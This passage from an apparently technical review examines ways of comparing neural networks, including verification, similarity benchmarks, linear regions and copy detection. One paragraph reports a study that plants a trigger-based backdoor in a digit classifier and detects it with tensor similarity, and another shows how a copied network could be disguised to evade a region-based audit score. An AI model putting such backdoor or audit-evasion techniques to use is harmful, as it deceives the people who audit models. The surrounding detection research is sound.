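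Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, apply differential methods to two runs of a single network to check whether nearby inputs always give similar outputs. Their program splits cases by whether the difference between the runs at a neuron is positive or negative, instead of splitting on each run's ReLU separately. It solved more of the 817 test problems than earlier methods did, but it can still fail to reach an answer. The problems included networks for colour photographs and traffic signs, but none compared two different networks.

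A third approach, from Li, Song and Li (2026) in *SimCert*, allows exceptions by requiring the gap to stay within ε on at least a share γ of the inputs in a box. They first bound the difference between the networks by two affine functions, then use a probability inequality to bound how often these functions leave the permitted range. Their tool also handles pruned networks by inserting zeros where neurons are missing. They report larger certified boxes than earlier methods on ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

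The inequalities can be very loose. In an example from the paper, x is uniform on [−1, 1], the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality, the older one, guarantees that the gap is within the tolerance on 13.9 per cent of inputs. Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance, raises this to 23.6 per cent. The two linear functions alone guarantee 77.8 per cent, because the upper one never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when x is below about −0.56.

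Random sampling is a strong alternative for this kind of guarantee. If the gap were within the tolerance on less than 99 per cent of inputs, the chance of drawing 2,062 inputs in a row without finding a larger gap would be below one in a billion. Drawing the inputs and running both networks on them takes little time and doesn't require access to the weights.

### What a test set can establish

The comparison that takes the least computation is to run both networks on a test set and count how often their labels differ. If they differ on 200 of 10,000 randomly drawn images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate within 1.4 percentage points of 2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If they never differ, the true rate is below about 0.03 per cent with the same confidence, which still allows up to about 300 disagreements per million inputs.

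These bounds hold for networks of any size, but only for inputs from the same source as the sample. They also assume that nobody used the test images to make the networks agree. If a student network was trained on the teacher's outputs for those images, a low rate of disagreement on them is weak evidence that the networks agree on new images.

A sampled rate does not bound the largest gap. Suppose we add three neurons to R that create a spike of height 5 on one ten-thousandth of the interval [−1, 2]. With 10,000 random inputs, there is a 37 per cent chance that none falls on the spike, in which case the two networks look identical. An attacker who knows the weights could easily find the spike.

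### Choosing between the worst case and the average

The spike also shows that the largest and average gaps can rank networks differently. The network with the spike differs from R by at most 5 and by only 0.00025 on average, while S differs from R by at most 0.1 and by 0.033 on average. S is therefore much closer to R by the largest gap but farther from it by the average gap.

The largest gap matters when one bad output could be disastrous or when someone may search for bad inputs, as with a collision-avoidance system. The average gap matters more when errors are tolerable and the inputs are predictable. A worst-case test also doesn't show how often a network exceeds the tolerance. In an example from Li and colleagues, two compressed networks both fail the test, but one exceeds the tolerance on 0.5 per cent of inputs and the other on 10 per cent.

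Both measures depend on the set of inputs. If the interval for R and S ends at 11 instead of 2, the average gap falls from 0.033 to 0.008 because the networks agree on the added stretch, while the largest gap stays at 0.1. For images, an average over all possible pixel values would mostly describe pictures that look like random noise. An average over real images is more useful, but it has to come from a sample.

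The largest gap over all possible pixel values may also occur on a noise image that the network will never receive. Restricting the proof to small boxes around known images avoids this but leaves out every other real image. Teuber, Kern and colleagues add that pruning always changes a network's behaviour somewhere, so two networks will rarely give the same label throughout a large part of the input space.

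## Whether region-based similarity predicts what networks do

Proofs that two networks agree are slow and cover limited sets of inputs, while a test set only supports conclusions about inputs from the same source. A similarity score would be valuable if it predicted disagreement on inputs that neither method covers. To do that, it has to rank pairs of networks in the same order as their disagreement on inputs that weren't used to compute the score. These could be new examples from the same source, examples from a different source ("shifted" inputs) or examples altered to cause errors ("adversarial" inputs). The score also has to predict disagreement better than simpler measures, such as the difference in accuracy or the share of labels that differ on a sample.

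For inputs from the same source as the test images, the simple predictors are hard to improve on, because a few thousand test images already give a close estimate of how often two classifiers disagree. Comparing regions could help more for shifted or adversarial inputs, where agreement on ordinary images may not predict agreement well.

### How to test a similarity measure

The usual test uses several networks that differ only in their random seeds. Researchers calculate the similarity score and the disagreement for every pair, rank the pairs by each measure, and compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if they are reversed and around 0 if they are unrelated.

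Across the three pairs R and −R, R and S, and I₀ and I₀.₅, the largest gap between outputs has a correlation of −1 with LayerDistance and 1 with the mean squared slope difference. But three pairs chosen to expose weaknesses can't show how either measure performs on trained networks.

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built *ReSi*, a benchmark of this kind for 24 measures of representational similarity, covering 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. For the first two tests, they trained ten networks for each combination of architecture and dataset, which gives 45 pairs per combination. The first test correlates similarity with the difference in accuracy. The second uses the difference in outputs, which is a better target because two equally accurate networks can make different mistakes. This difference is measured by the share of predicted labels that differ and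 by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two networks' class probabilities, which is larger when the probabilities are further apart.

The other four tests use known differences between networks. For example, one checks whether a measure can separate networks trained on correct labels from networks trained on partly or wholly random ones. *ReSi* scores this by the area under a precision–recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) also tests whether measures can separate networks by architecture or training method.

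The table shows some of the results for BERT, a language model, on film reviews and for ResNet18 on photographs from 100 classes:

| Measure | BERT, accuracy | BERT, outputs | ResNet18, accuracy | ResNet18, outputs | ResNet18, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes with rotations | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.17 | 0.54 | −0.11 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
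| One-to-one correlation match | −0.33 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

No measure did well on all the tests. CKA, for example, separated the ResNets perfectly by how random their training labels were, but its correlation with differences in their outputs was only 0.30. Recognising a network that memorised random labels is much easier than ranking ordinary networks trained from different seeds.

These correlations are also uncertain. With 45 independent pairs, a correlation would have to reach about 0.29 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The threshold here is probably higher because each network appears in nine pairs, which makes the pairs dependent. The benchmark uses the same inputs to calculate the similarities and the differences in outputs, so it does not test prediction on new inputs.

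### Newer scores and shifted inputs

*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) added four measures to the benchmark. Two of them, AD-CKA and AD-DistCorr, combine several layers of each network. They turn each layer's table of similarities between inputs into a table of probabilities for a random walk between inputs. Multiplying a network's probability tables gives the probabilities for a walk that takes one step in each layer, and the measures compare these combined tables across networks.

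For SmolLM2, a larger language model, AD-DistCorr had a correlation of 0.74 with differences in outputs, while the best earlier measure had 0.57. This is the strongest result in the main comparison. Combining the deepest layers worked best for differences in outputs, while combining layers spread across the network worked best for accuracy. If the layers were chosen after seeing these scores, the scores would probably be lower on new networks.

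The results for images are much weaker. For four image architectures, the highest correlations between any of 28 measures and differences in accuracy were 0.38, 0.32, 0.19 and 0.18. If the measures were all independent and unrelated to accuracy, the highest correlation would still average about 0.30 with 45 pairs. Many of the measures are closely related, which lowers this figure, but the dependence between pairs raises it.

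Khandait and Gerken also tested shifted inputs, using a benchmark that Ding, Denain and Steinhardt published in 2021. The benchmark compares BERT networks trained from different seeds by their accuracy on two language tests, one on antonyms and one on numbers. AD-CKA had correlations of 0.41 and 0.29 on the antonym test, and 0.20 and 0.14 on the number test, using two kinds of rank correlation. The three older measures tested had correlations between 0.02 and 0.24. Even the best measure is therefore a weak predictor of how differently two networks will perform on shifted inputs.

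None of these 28 measures compares regions. The one called "Jaccard" is unrelated to LayerDistance. It finds each input's nearest neighbours in each network's activations and counts how many of these neighbours the two networks share, as in the third row of the table. The measure most similar to LayerDistance is the one-to-one correlation match, which pairs neurons by how strongly their activations correlate. Its results were modest, but LayerDistance uses different information and might do better or worse.

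Results for other similarity measures may not hold for region-based ones, because the measures ignore different changes to the activations. Klabunde and colleagues argue in their survey that a measure should ignore exactly the changes that leave the activations equivalent, and they list which changes each measure ignores. Many of these measures ignore rotations, but region-based measures do not, because a rotation generally changes which activations are positive.

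The benchmark could test region-based measures on only some of its models. Its ResNets and VGGs use ReLU, but BERT, SmolLM2 and the vision transformers use smooth activation functions and so have no linear regions. Even for a ResNet, the benchmark averages each neuron's activations over the whole image, so a value is zero only if the neuron is off at every position. The on/off patterns would have to be taken before this averaging.

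### The number of regions near the data

There is more evidence on whether regions predict the behaviour of a single network. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested whether the number of regions indicates how nonlinear a trained network is. They drew 1,024 closed paths in input space, each passing through a CIFAR training image and slightly shifted copies of it, and counted the regions along each path.

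They compared this count with absolute deviation. For each straight stretch of a path, they took the straight line between the network's outputs at the two ends. The absolute deviation is the area between this line and the network's actual output. On [−1, 2], for example, it is 0.5 for R and zero for every member of the identity family, whose output is a straight line.

The number of regions was almost unrelated to the deviation. Spearman's correlation between the two across the paths ranged from −0.15 to 0.27 for an eight-layer VGG and a narrow ResNet18. Gamba and colleagues also trained networks on partly random labels until the networks had memorised every label, which requires a more nonlinear function. The deviation was higher than with correct labels on at least 99 per cent of paths in both architectures. The number of regions was higher on 78 to 100 per cent of paths in the ResNet,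 but it was generally lower in the VGG, where it rose on almost no paths.

The number of regions did not follow test error either. Gamba and colleagues trained ResNets of increasing width on data with 20 per cent random labels. In the middle of the range, test error rose until the networks were just wide enough to memorise the training data, then fell again as they became wider (a pattern called double descent). The deviation rose and fell with the test error, while the number of regions kept rising.

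They explain this by suggesting that neighbouring regions in wide networks may have nearly the same affine map. This also matters when comparing networks, because most measures of partitions weight every boundary equally. Adding 0.001ρ(x − 0.5) to R changes the output by at most 0.0015 on [−1, 2], but the new boundary cuts the middle region in half. The variation of information between the old and new partitions is 0.23 nats, about half the value for R and S, whose outputs differ by up to 0.1. Weighting each boundary by how much the slope changes there would almost remove the effect.

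The experiment is evidence against comparing networks by region counts, as are the differences in accuracy between SimSiam and BYOL on MNIST. But the experiment tested the number of regions, not their positions, so it does not show that comparing partitions fails.

### Activation patterns and individual errors

Activation patterns can help predict errors. In *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) estimated how reliable a network's answer is for each test image. Their score is low, meaning reliable, if the network correctly classifies many training images with similar activation patterns. Each training image's weight falls as the Hamming distance between its pattern and the test image's pattern grows. For large networks, they used only the pattern in the last ReLU layer.

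In one experiment, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the reliability score could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from those in two other datasets, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table gives the probability that a random CIFAR-100 or SVHN image gets a worse score than a random CIFAR-10 image. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Reliability score | CIFAR-100, VGG16 | CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | SVHN, VGG16 | SVHN, ResNet50 |
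|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns | 0.858 | 0.862 | 0.886 | 0.915 |
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 0.853 | 0.822 | 0.869 | 0.858 |
| Distance to the nearest cluster | 0.862 | 0.867 | 0.870 | 0.892 |

Ji and colleagues tuned their method only on familiar images, so the unfamiliar images were a fair test. Patterns did better than entropy in all four cases, but distances between ordinary activations did about as well as patterns. For detecting mistakes on familiar images, entropy was slightly better on average.

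This is the best evidence here that activation patterns contain information about behaviour on shifted inputs. But the score applies to one network at a time. Two networks may be more likely to disagree on an image unfamiliar to both, but the experiment did not test this. Even if this is true, it would help to find the images on which a given pair disagrees, but not necessarily to rank different pairs.

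### Decision regions across seeds

A decision region is the set of inputs to which a classifier gives the same label, and it can contain a huge number of linear regions. Somepalli and others reported in 2022 that networks with the same architecture but different seeds have very similar decision regions, especially if the networks are wide. They compared the regions on planes that each pass through three images. The similarity was lowest for networks just wide enough to memorise their training data, which is also the width at which Gamba and colleagues found the greatest nonlinearity.

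Such results do not show that the networks have similar linear regions. If we turn each small network into a classifier by adding a second output that is always 0.5, every member of the identity family changes its label at x = 0.5, regardless of where its hidden neurons switch. Conversely, R and −R have the same linear regions, but their labels differ everywhere above 0.5, which is half of the interval [−1, 2]. Comparing decision regions measures functional similarity, because it compares labels on a chosen slice of the input space. Region-based measures could be tested on how well they predict this similarity.

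### Changing a network's insides but not its outputs

Braun and colleagues proved for linear networks that functional and representational similarity need not coincide. These networks have no activation boundaries, so the proofs do not apply directly to regions. In the same paper, however, they also experimented with ReLU networks. In one experiment, they trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, then changed its weights until the activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

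They also used changes that leave the outputs exactly the same, at least on the training data. Some of these affect regions and others don't:

| Change | Activation regions | LayerDistance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a neuron and halve both outgoing weights | Same | 0, because the method discards duplicates |
| Rescale a neuron | Same | 0 |
| Add neurons with outgoing weights of zero | Extra boundaries | 0, because the extra neurons stay unpaired |
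| Change first-layer weights in directions in which the data never vary | Same at the data, different elsewhere | 0 on the data, usually above 0 on a larger box |

The third row can be misleading. If each of two copies of a network gets its own set of unused neurons, the layers have equal sizes and the method has to pair the unused neurons with neurons in the other copy. LayerDistance then rises, although the outputs are still equal. In the fourth row, however, the outputs also change for inputs away from the data. Braun and colleagues added noise to the inputs and found that networks with this change made more errors. A comparison on a larger box could therefore reveal a real difference that doesn't appear on the training images.

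Two ReLU networks can still have the same regions but different outputs, as R and −R do. The opposite case, different regions with the same outputs, is more restricted, but Gegenfurtner and colleagues proved this only for networks that compute exactly the same function. Trained networks almost always agree only approximately or only on the data, and no comparable theorem in the work described here covers them.

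*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) seems to contradict part of this by concluding that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, but the two papers define functional similarity differently. Braun and colleagues compare the networks' outputs, while the 2026 paper defines it by whether the information in two sets of activations is equally usable for predicting an output. By that definition R and −R are functionally similar, since a new output layer could turn either into the other. This definition may suit someone who plans to retrain the output layer, but not someone who needs to know whether one network can replace another.

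### When stitching succeeds for the wrong reason

A functional test can also mislead if it involves fitting something to the networks. Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. They then stitched layers together with a connecting map, which they either trained to produce correct labels or fitted to reproduce the receiving network's own activations as closely as possible, a method called direct matching.

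They checked whether each method could identify matching layers. Within one network, every layer should be most similar to itself. Across two networks, it should be most similar to the layer at the same depth. The table shows how often this was the case:

| Measure | ResNet, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet, different seeds | Transformer, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map trained on labels, judged by accuracy | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
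| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, judged by remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

When the map was trained on labels, a layer often seemed more similar to another layer of the same network than to itself. In one ResNet, stitching the last of eight blocks back to the first kept almost all of the accuracy. But the map had found unusual activations that led to the right labels, and a detector could distinguish them perfectly from those the receiving layers normally get.

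LayerDistance and the measures for whole partitions avoid this problem because they don't fit such a map. The MNIST mapping study fitted its local maps much as direct matching does but judged them by accuracy. The table above suggests that the distance remaining after the fit is more informative than accuracy.

The layer test would also be a simple first check for region-based measures. Guessing would identify one layer in eight for these ResNets, and a measure that does no better is unlikely to detect the subtler differences between two networks' outputs. A measure that passes may still predict output differences poorly, as CKA does for ResNets.

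### A functional measure computed from weights

Tensor similarity requires neither sampling nor regions. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) calculates it directly from the weights of multilinear networks, which multiply linear functions together instead of applying ReLU. For example, a neuron might compute x(x + y), so a network with one such layer is a quadratic polynomial. Networks with different weights can compute the same polynomial, and comparing the polynomials shows that they match.

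The score is the cosine between two functions f and g, averaged over inputs from a standard normal distribution:

similarity = E[f · g] / √(E[f · f] × E[g · g]).

For f = x² and g = x(x + y), the averages are E[f · g] = 3, E[f · f] = 3 and E[g · g] = 4, so the similarity is 3/√12 ≈ 0.87. For polynomials, these averages can be computed from the weights, and working layer by layer keeps the computation manageable in deeper networks. The score is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. It would therefore distinguish f from −f, but not f from 100f, even though the outputs of f and 100f can be far apart.

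Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared region-based similarity with other measures by following networks through training. In one experiment, they gave a network that recognises house numbers a backdoor, a hidden rule to label any image with a small black diamond as a nine. The backdoor worked on 96 per cent of the marked images, while accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81 per cent. They then compared saved copies of the network from before and after the change. The table gives the average similarity within these two groups minus the average similarity between them, so a higher value means a clearer separation.

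| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "nine" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on marked images | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on marked images worked best but requires knowing the mark. Tensor similarity revealed a change without that knowledge. The measures' values are not entirely comparable, because some vary more than others even without a backdoor. In a second experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues removed the nines from the training data after the network had learned them. By the score for the output "nine", the network then fell in the same group as the copies from before it had seen any nines.

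Across 101 copies of a small language model saved during training, the older measures separated only the earliest copies from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several distinct stages. These experiments show that tensor similarity detects changes within one training run, but they do not test whether it ranks separately trained networks by how much they disagree.

The method does not work for ReLU networks in general, because they are not polynomials. With one hidden layer and no biases, however, a standard formula gives the same averages. For two neurons whose weight vectors a and b are at an angle θ,

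E[ρ(a · x) ρ(b · x)] = |a| |b| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π.

To get E[f · g], we multiply this average by the two output weights and sum over every pair of neurons, one from each network. If the neurons have biases, each average becomes a two-dimensional integral that we can evaluate numerically. Deeper networks have no simple formula, because the inputs to the second layer are no longer normally distributed.

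The backdoor result may not carry over to ReLU networks, even where the averages can be computed. A ReLU network can change in one small area while staying the same everywhere else, as the narrow spike added to R showed, and such a spike barely affects an average. The network in the backdoor experiment could not change this way because it had a single multilinear layer and so computed a quadratic polynomial.

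### The test that is missing

The number of regions is the only region-based predictor that has clearly failed here, as it did not track nonlinearity or test error. Gradient similarity, which compares slopes rather than boundaries, had mixed results in Dhawan's study.

None of the studies described here tests, across many pairs of networks, whether disagreement correlates with LayerDistance, the Rand index, variation of information or the correlation of Hamming distances, so it is still unknown whether these measures predict it. Kutomanov's ellipse experiment compared only one pair, which cannot produce a ranking. For now, LayerDistance, whether low or high, is not evidence of whether two networks will behave alike on new inputs.

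The missing test would take fairly little work, since the ResNets and VGGs from *ReSi* are public. One could compute the region-based scores on half of the test images, then measure how often the networks disagree on the other half, on blurred or noisy copies and on adversarial examples. The scores would have to predict this disagreement better than the share of first-half images that the networks label differently. A convincing test would need more than ten networks, since ten give only 45 pairs, while forty would give 780.

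## What region comparisons can support in claims of transparency

Some researchers argue that ReLU networks are transparent because of their linear regions, or that comparing regions can help audit models and detect copies. "Transparent" here means that people can understand how a network reaches its decisions, not that a layer lets breakpoints through to the output. The table lists four of these arguments.

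| Subject | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Affine rules | A ReLU network applies one affine rule on each activation region. Anyone with the weights can compute the rule. People can understand affine rules. | People can understand the network's decisions. |
| Decision trees | Every ReLU network has a decision tree with the same outputs. People can follow decision trees. | People can follow the network's reasoning. |
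| Audit | An approved network behaves acceptably. A new network has a low distance from it. Networks with a low distance behave alike. | The new network behaves acceptably. |
| Copying | A copy keeps the original's regions. Separately trained networks have different regions. | If two networks have nearly the same regions, one is a copy of the other. |

### Reading the affine rule behind a decision

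The mathematical premises about affine rules are true. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) uses them to build exact explanations, in which a region's inequalities show where an affine rule applies and the rule shows what the network computes there.

Such a rule is faithful by construction, meaning it matches what the network does. Many explanation methods lack this guarantee. LIME, for example, only fits a simple model to the network's outputs at altered copies of an input. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, trained a small network to compute the absolute value of x. The exact rules had the correct slopes of −1 and 1. LIME's importance scores formed either plateaus or an S-shaped curve, depending on the settings.

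Exact rules are most useful when a network has a few inputs with clear meanings. If a network scores loan applicants by income, debt and age, the slope for age is exactly how much the score changes per year of age, as long as the applicant stays in the same region.

With images, the rule for one region can contain more numbers than the network has parameters. An MNIST network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons has 59,210 parameters. Each of its rules has 785 numbers for each of the ten outputs and up to 192 inequalities of 785 numbers each, for a total of up to 158,570 numbers. Some of the inequalities may be redundant, but even the 7,850 numbers of the affine map are too many to read. A slope for a single pixel also means little to someone who recognises digits by their strokes.

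The linear rule for one image probably won't apply to the next, because nearly every image has its own region. The rule can also mispredict what happens when the original image changes. At x = 0.5 the ramp R follows the rule x, which would give 1.5 at x = 1.5, but R outputs 1 there. Similarly, changing one pixel from black to white can take an image across many region boundaries, and then the pixel's slope does not predict the effect.

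An approximate explanation can sometimes be more useful than an exact one. If we add the fine zigzag of height 0.001 to R, the slope between 0 and 1 alternates between 0 and 2. Depending on the region, the exact rule then shows x having either no effect or twice the effect it has over any longer distance. A straight line fitted to a wider stretch would have a slope close to 1.

### Rewriting the network as a decision tree

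Monke and colleagues convert networks into trees with an algorithm called RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation). Each level of the tree corresponds to one hidden neuron, and each node tests whether that neuron's pre-activation is above zero. The path to a node fixes the states of all neurons in earlier layers, so the test is a linear inequality in the original inputs. Each leaf holds the affine map for the activation pattern along its path.

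The tree for R first tests whether x is above 0. If not, the output is 0. If so, the tree tests whether x is above 1, and the output is 1 if it is and x if it isn't. The tree for a member of the identity family I_c tests whether x is above −c, but the output is x either way. An exact tree can therefore contain tests that make no difference to the output.

A full tree for 96 neurons would have 2⁹⁶ leaves, so RENTT builds only the paths that the available data follow. Monke and colleagues report these sizes, among others:

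| Task | Hidden neurons | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of x | 12 | 39 |
| 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃ | 12 | 48 |
| Species of iris | 12 | 114 |
| Acceptability of cars | 12 | 398 |
| Type of forest cover | 96 | 7,638,684 |

The absolute value needs only one test and the linear function needs none, so most of the nodes in the first two trees reflect how the networks are built. The iris tree classifies 77 per cent of flowers correctly, and its tests combine all four measurements. An ordinary decision tree with two or three tests, each on a single measurement, usually gets more than 90 per cent right. Someone who wants a readable tree for this task would do better to train one directly.

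Each test in the forest tree combines up to 54 inputs, and reading the whole tree at one node per second, without a break, would take 88 days. Monke and colleagues call such trees "too complex to understand" and summarise them with importance scores for the inputs. They have not tested whether the scores help users.

RENTT is far more efficient than an earlier exact method. Its running time grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for the older method. Even so, a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would need an estimated 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory.

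A tree that leaves out unused paths is also exact only for the data used to build it. It has no path for an input with a new activation pattern, so someone has to add one from the original network. For image classifiers, this would happen with nearly every new image.

### What the importance scores measure

RENTT calculates two scores for each input of a network. The effect is the slope, and the contribution is the slope times the input's value. Monke and colleagues treat these scores as the ground truth and find that established methods often give very different ones. They conclude that these methods fail to capture the true importance of the inputs.

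Some of the differences arise because the methods measure different things. For the linear function 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, the Shapley Effects method gave x₁ a score of 0.057 and x₂ a score of 0.0034. Monke and colleagues regard these scores as too low and the gap between them as too large. But Shapley Effects measures how much of the output's variance comes from each input. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and vary equally, x₁ should account for 4², or 16, times as much variance as x₂, and its reported score is about 17 times as large. The method therefore seems to have correctly measured a different quantity from the one Monke and colleagues had in mind.

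Monke and colleagues also applied each explanation method to both a network and its tree. BreakDown uses only a model's outputs, so it should give the same scores for both. The scores matched to within 0.001 per cent on a diabetes task with two classes, but differed by 225 to 278 per cent on three tasks with more classes. Monke and colleagues attribute the differences to the explanation methods, but they could also come from a mismatch in the comparison, such as using different classes or output scales for the two models.

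One weakness of RENTT's global scores is that they give every region that contains data the same weight. R has slopes of 0, 1 and 0 on its three regions, so the global effect of x is 1/3. Adding 0.001ρ(x − 0.5) splits the middle region and raises the effect to about 1/2, although the output barely changes. Weighting each region by its number of examples would largely prevent this.

### Audits and copied models

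Kutomanov writes that canonical representations and similarity metrics "can greatly simplify certification, verification, and monitoring processes". For example, an auditor could test one network thoroughly, then use LayerDistance to decide whether an updated version needs the same tests. But LayerDistance would miss any change to the output layer. An equivalence proof or a comparison of outputs on new examples would address the auditor's question directly.

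Kutomanov also proposes the score for "objectively assessing whether one model is derivative or a copy of another". Regions are better suited to this purpose, because separately trained networks can give similar outputs without having the same neurons. If all 64 first-layer neurons of a dense network with hundreds of inputs nearly matched those of another, the match would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

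A close match between two networks' linear regions wouldn't prove that one network is a copy of the other. Both might come from the same public model, or have started training from the same initial weights. The similarity score is also symmetric, so it can't show which network came first. Calculating it requires access to the weights or activations, which the owner of a suspected copy may refuse to provide.

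Kutomanov's experiment also shows that false accusations of copying are possible, because a threshold above 0.17 would label one of the two separately trained ellipse networks as a copy of the other.

Someone who copies I₀ can easily hide the copy by changing c to −1.9, which moves the switching point from 0 to 1.9. The output is still x, but the LayerDistance from the original on [−1, 2] is now 0.68.

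The ramp can be disguised even better. Since ρ(t) = t + ρ(−t), we can write it as

R(x) = ρ(−x) − ρ(1 − x) + 1.

Each neuron is now active where its counterpart in the original was not. The two networks have the same architecture and compute the same function, but their LayerDistance is 0.83. In other networks with one hidden layer, the extra terms may not cancel as they do here, but one additional neuron per output can compute them. A large enough bias keeps this neuron active throughout the box, so LayerDistance discards it.

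Comparing whole partitions would expose the rewritten ramp, because its boundaries have not moved, but would not expose the altered I₀. A copier could also train a new network from scratch on the original's outputs. The new network would behave like the original without reusing its neurons, so even a reliable test for copied regions could miss it.

A usable test would need at least the following:

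| Requirement | For an audit | For detecting copies |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold | A distance below which behaviour remains acceptable | A distance that separate training almost never produces |
| An error rate | How often a harmful change passes | How often the test accuses an independent model or misses a copy |
| Scores for unrelated models | Networks with different seeds and tasks | The same, plus models that share a public ancestor |
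| Resistance to disguise | Harmful changes designed to keep the score low | Harmless changes designed to raise the score |

The preprint provides none of these, and estimating an error rate takes many test cases. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of harmful changes pass an audit, someone would have to test about 300 independent harmful changes and find that none pass.

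Even a 1 per cent error rate may be too high for detecting copies. Suppose a company screens 10,000 models, ten of which are copies of its own. A test that flags every copy and 1 per cent of the other models would flag about 110 models, about 100 of which would not be copies. The company would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

### Using patterns to choose which labels to test

Activation patterns can be useful in an audit if another test checks the result. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) examine whether a network's decision about a person depends on a few training labels that may be biased. Trying every combination of labels is impractical, so they first rank the training examples by the average of two scores.

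The program uses two scores to rank training labels. One comes from linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels and each weight shows a label's influence. The other is the share of hidden neurons in the same state for the training example and for the person the decision is about, with later layers counting more. The program flips the highest-ranked labels, retrains the network and checks whether the decision changes.

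Kim and colleagues compared this ranking with choosing examples at random and with choosing those closest to the person by ordinary distance. The table gives the number of people for whom each method found a change of labels that reversed the decision, for six of their seven datasets:

| Dataset | People tested | Combined ranking | Random choice | Closest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 121 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
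| German | 182 | 38 | 17 | 15 |
| Compas | 200 | 27 | 10 | 5 |
| Default | 200 | 18 | 5 | 8 |
| Bank | 200 | 24 | 9 | 11 |
| Adult | 200 | 44 | 15 | 15 |

For the two smaller datasets, Student and German, the researchers also tried every eligible label one at a time. They found they could reverse the decision for 24 people in Student and 38 in German, so the ranking missed only four cases. The table does not separate the contributions of activation patterns and linear regression, but Kim and colleagues report that the combination worked better than either score alone.

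The patterns only guide the search. A poor ranking can make the search miss cases, but retraining with the same random seed shows whether a suggested change works. If the decision reverses, the network's answer depends on those labels, but the labels were not necessarily biased. The method compares inputs within one network, so it does not support using region scores to compare two networks.

### Networks without exact regions

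Exact partitions into linear regions exist only for piecewise-linear networks. Monke and colleagues write that ReLU and its variants dominate modern deep learning, but many language models use smooth activation functions instead. BERT uses GELU, while SmolLM2 and Meta's Llama models use SwiGLU. Companies often don't publish which activation functions their leading commercial models use.

ReLU multiplies a neuron's pre-activation t by 0 or 1. GELU multiplies it by the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, which is 0.16 at t = −1, 0.54 at t = 0.1 and 0.98 at t = 2. The multiplier changes with every input, so no region has a single affine map. We can still record whether each pre-activation is above zero, but we learn less about the network from it than we would with ReLU. GELU multiplies −0.1 by 0.46 and 0.1 by 0.54, which are similar factors, but the two values have different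 digits in the activation pattern.

A smooth network still has a slope at each input, but no single obvious affine rule. At t = 1, GELU multiplies its input by 0.84 but has a slope of 1.08, so freezing the multiplier gives a different map from following the slope. For ReLU, the two maps are the same.

SwiGLU goes further by multiplying one weighted sum of the inputs by another that has been passed through Swish, which is t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This product would keep the function from being piecewise affine even if ReLU replaced Swish. For example, x·ρ(x) equals x² when x is positive.

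Attention also removes the affine pieces. In a language model, it combines information from different tokens (words or parts of words) by taking weighted averages, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves. Suppose two tokens have the values x and 0, and their scores are also x and 0. Softmax turns the scores into the weights eˣ/(eˣ + 1) and 1/(eˣ + 1), so the average is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the Swish function, which is not affine on any interval. Holding the weights fixed makes the average linear in the values, but those weights are generally correct only for the original input.

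Normalisation can have the same effect, depending on the type. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, uses fixed averages and variances after training, so it is affine. Many language models use layer normalisation or a variant called RMS normalisation, which rescale each input by its own size. For example, RMS normalisation maps (x, 1) to a pair whose first entry is x/√((x² + 1)/2), so doubling x from 1 to 2 raises that entry only from 1 to 1.26.

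Even with ReLU neurons, a transformer has no exact partition of its input space into linear regions. Each block of ReLU neurons has exact regions in its own input space, but two separately trained models do not share that hidden space. Comparing the models' outputs on a sample of inputs works with any activation function.

### The polytope lens

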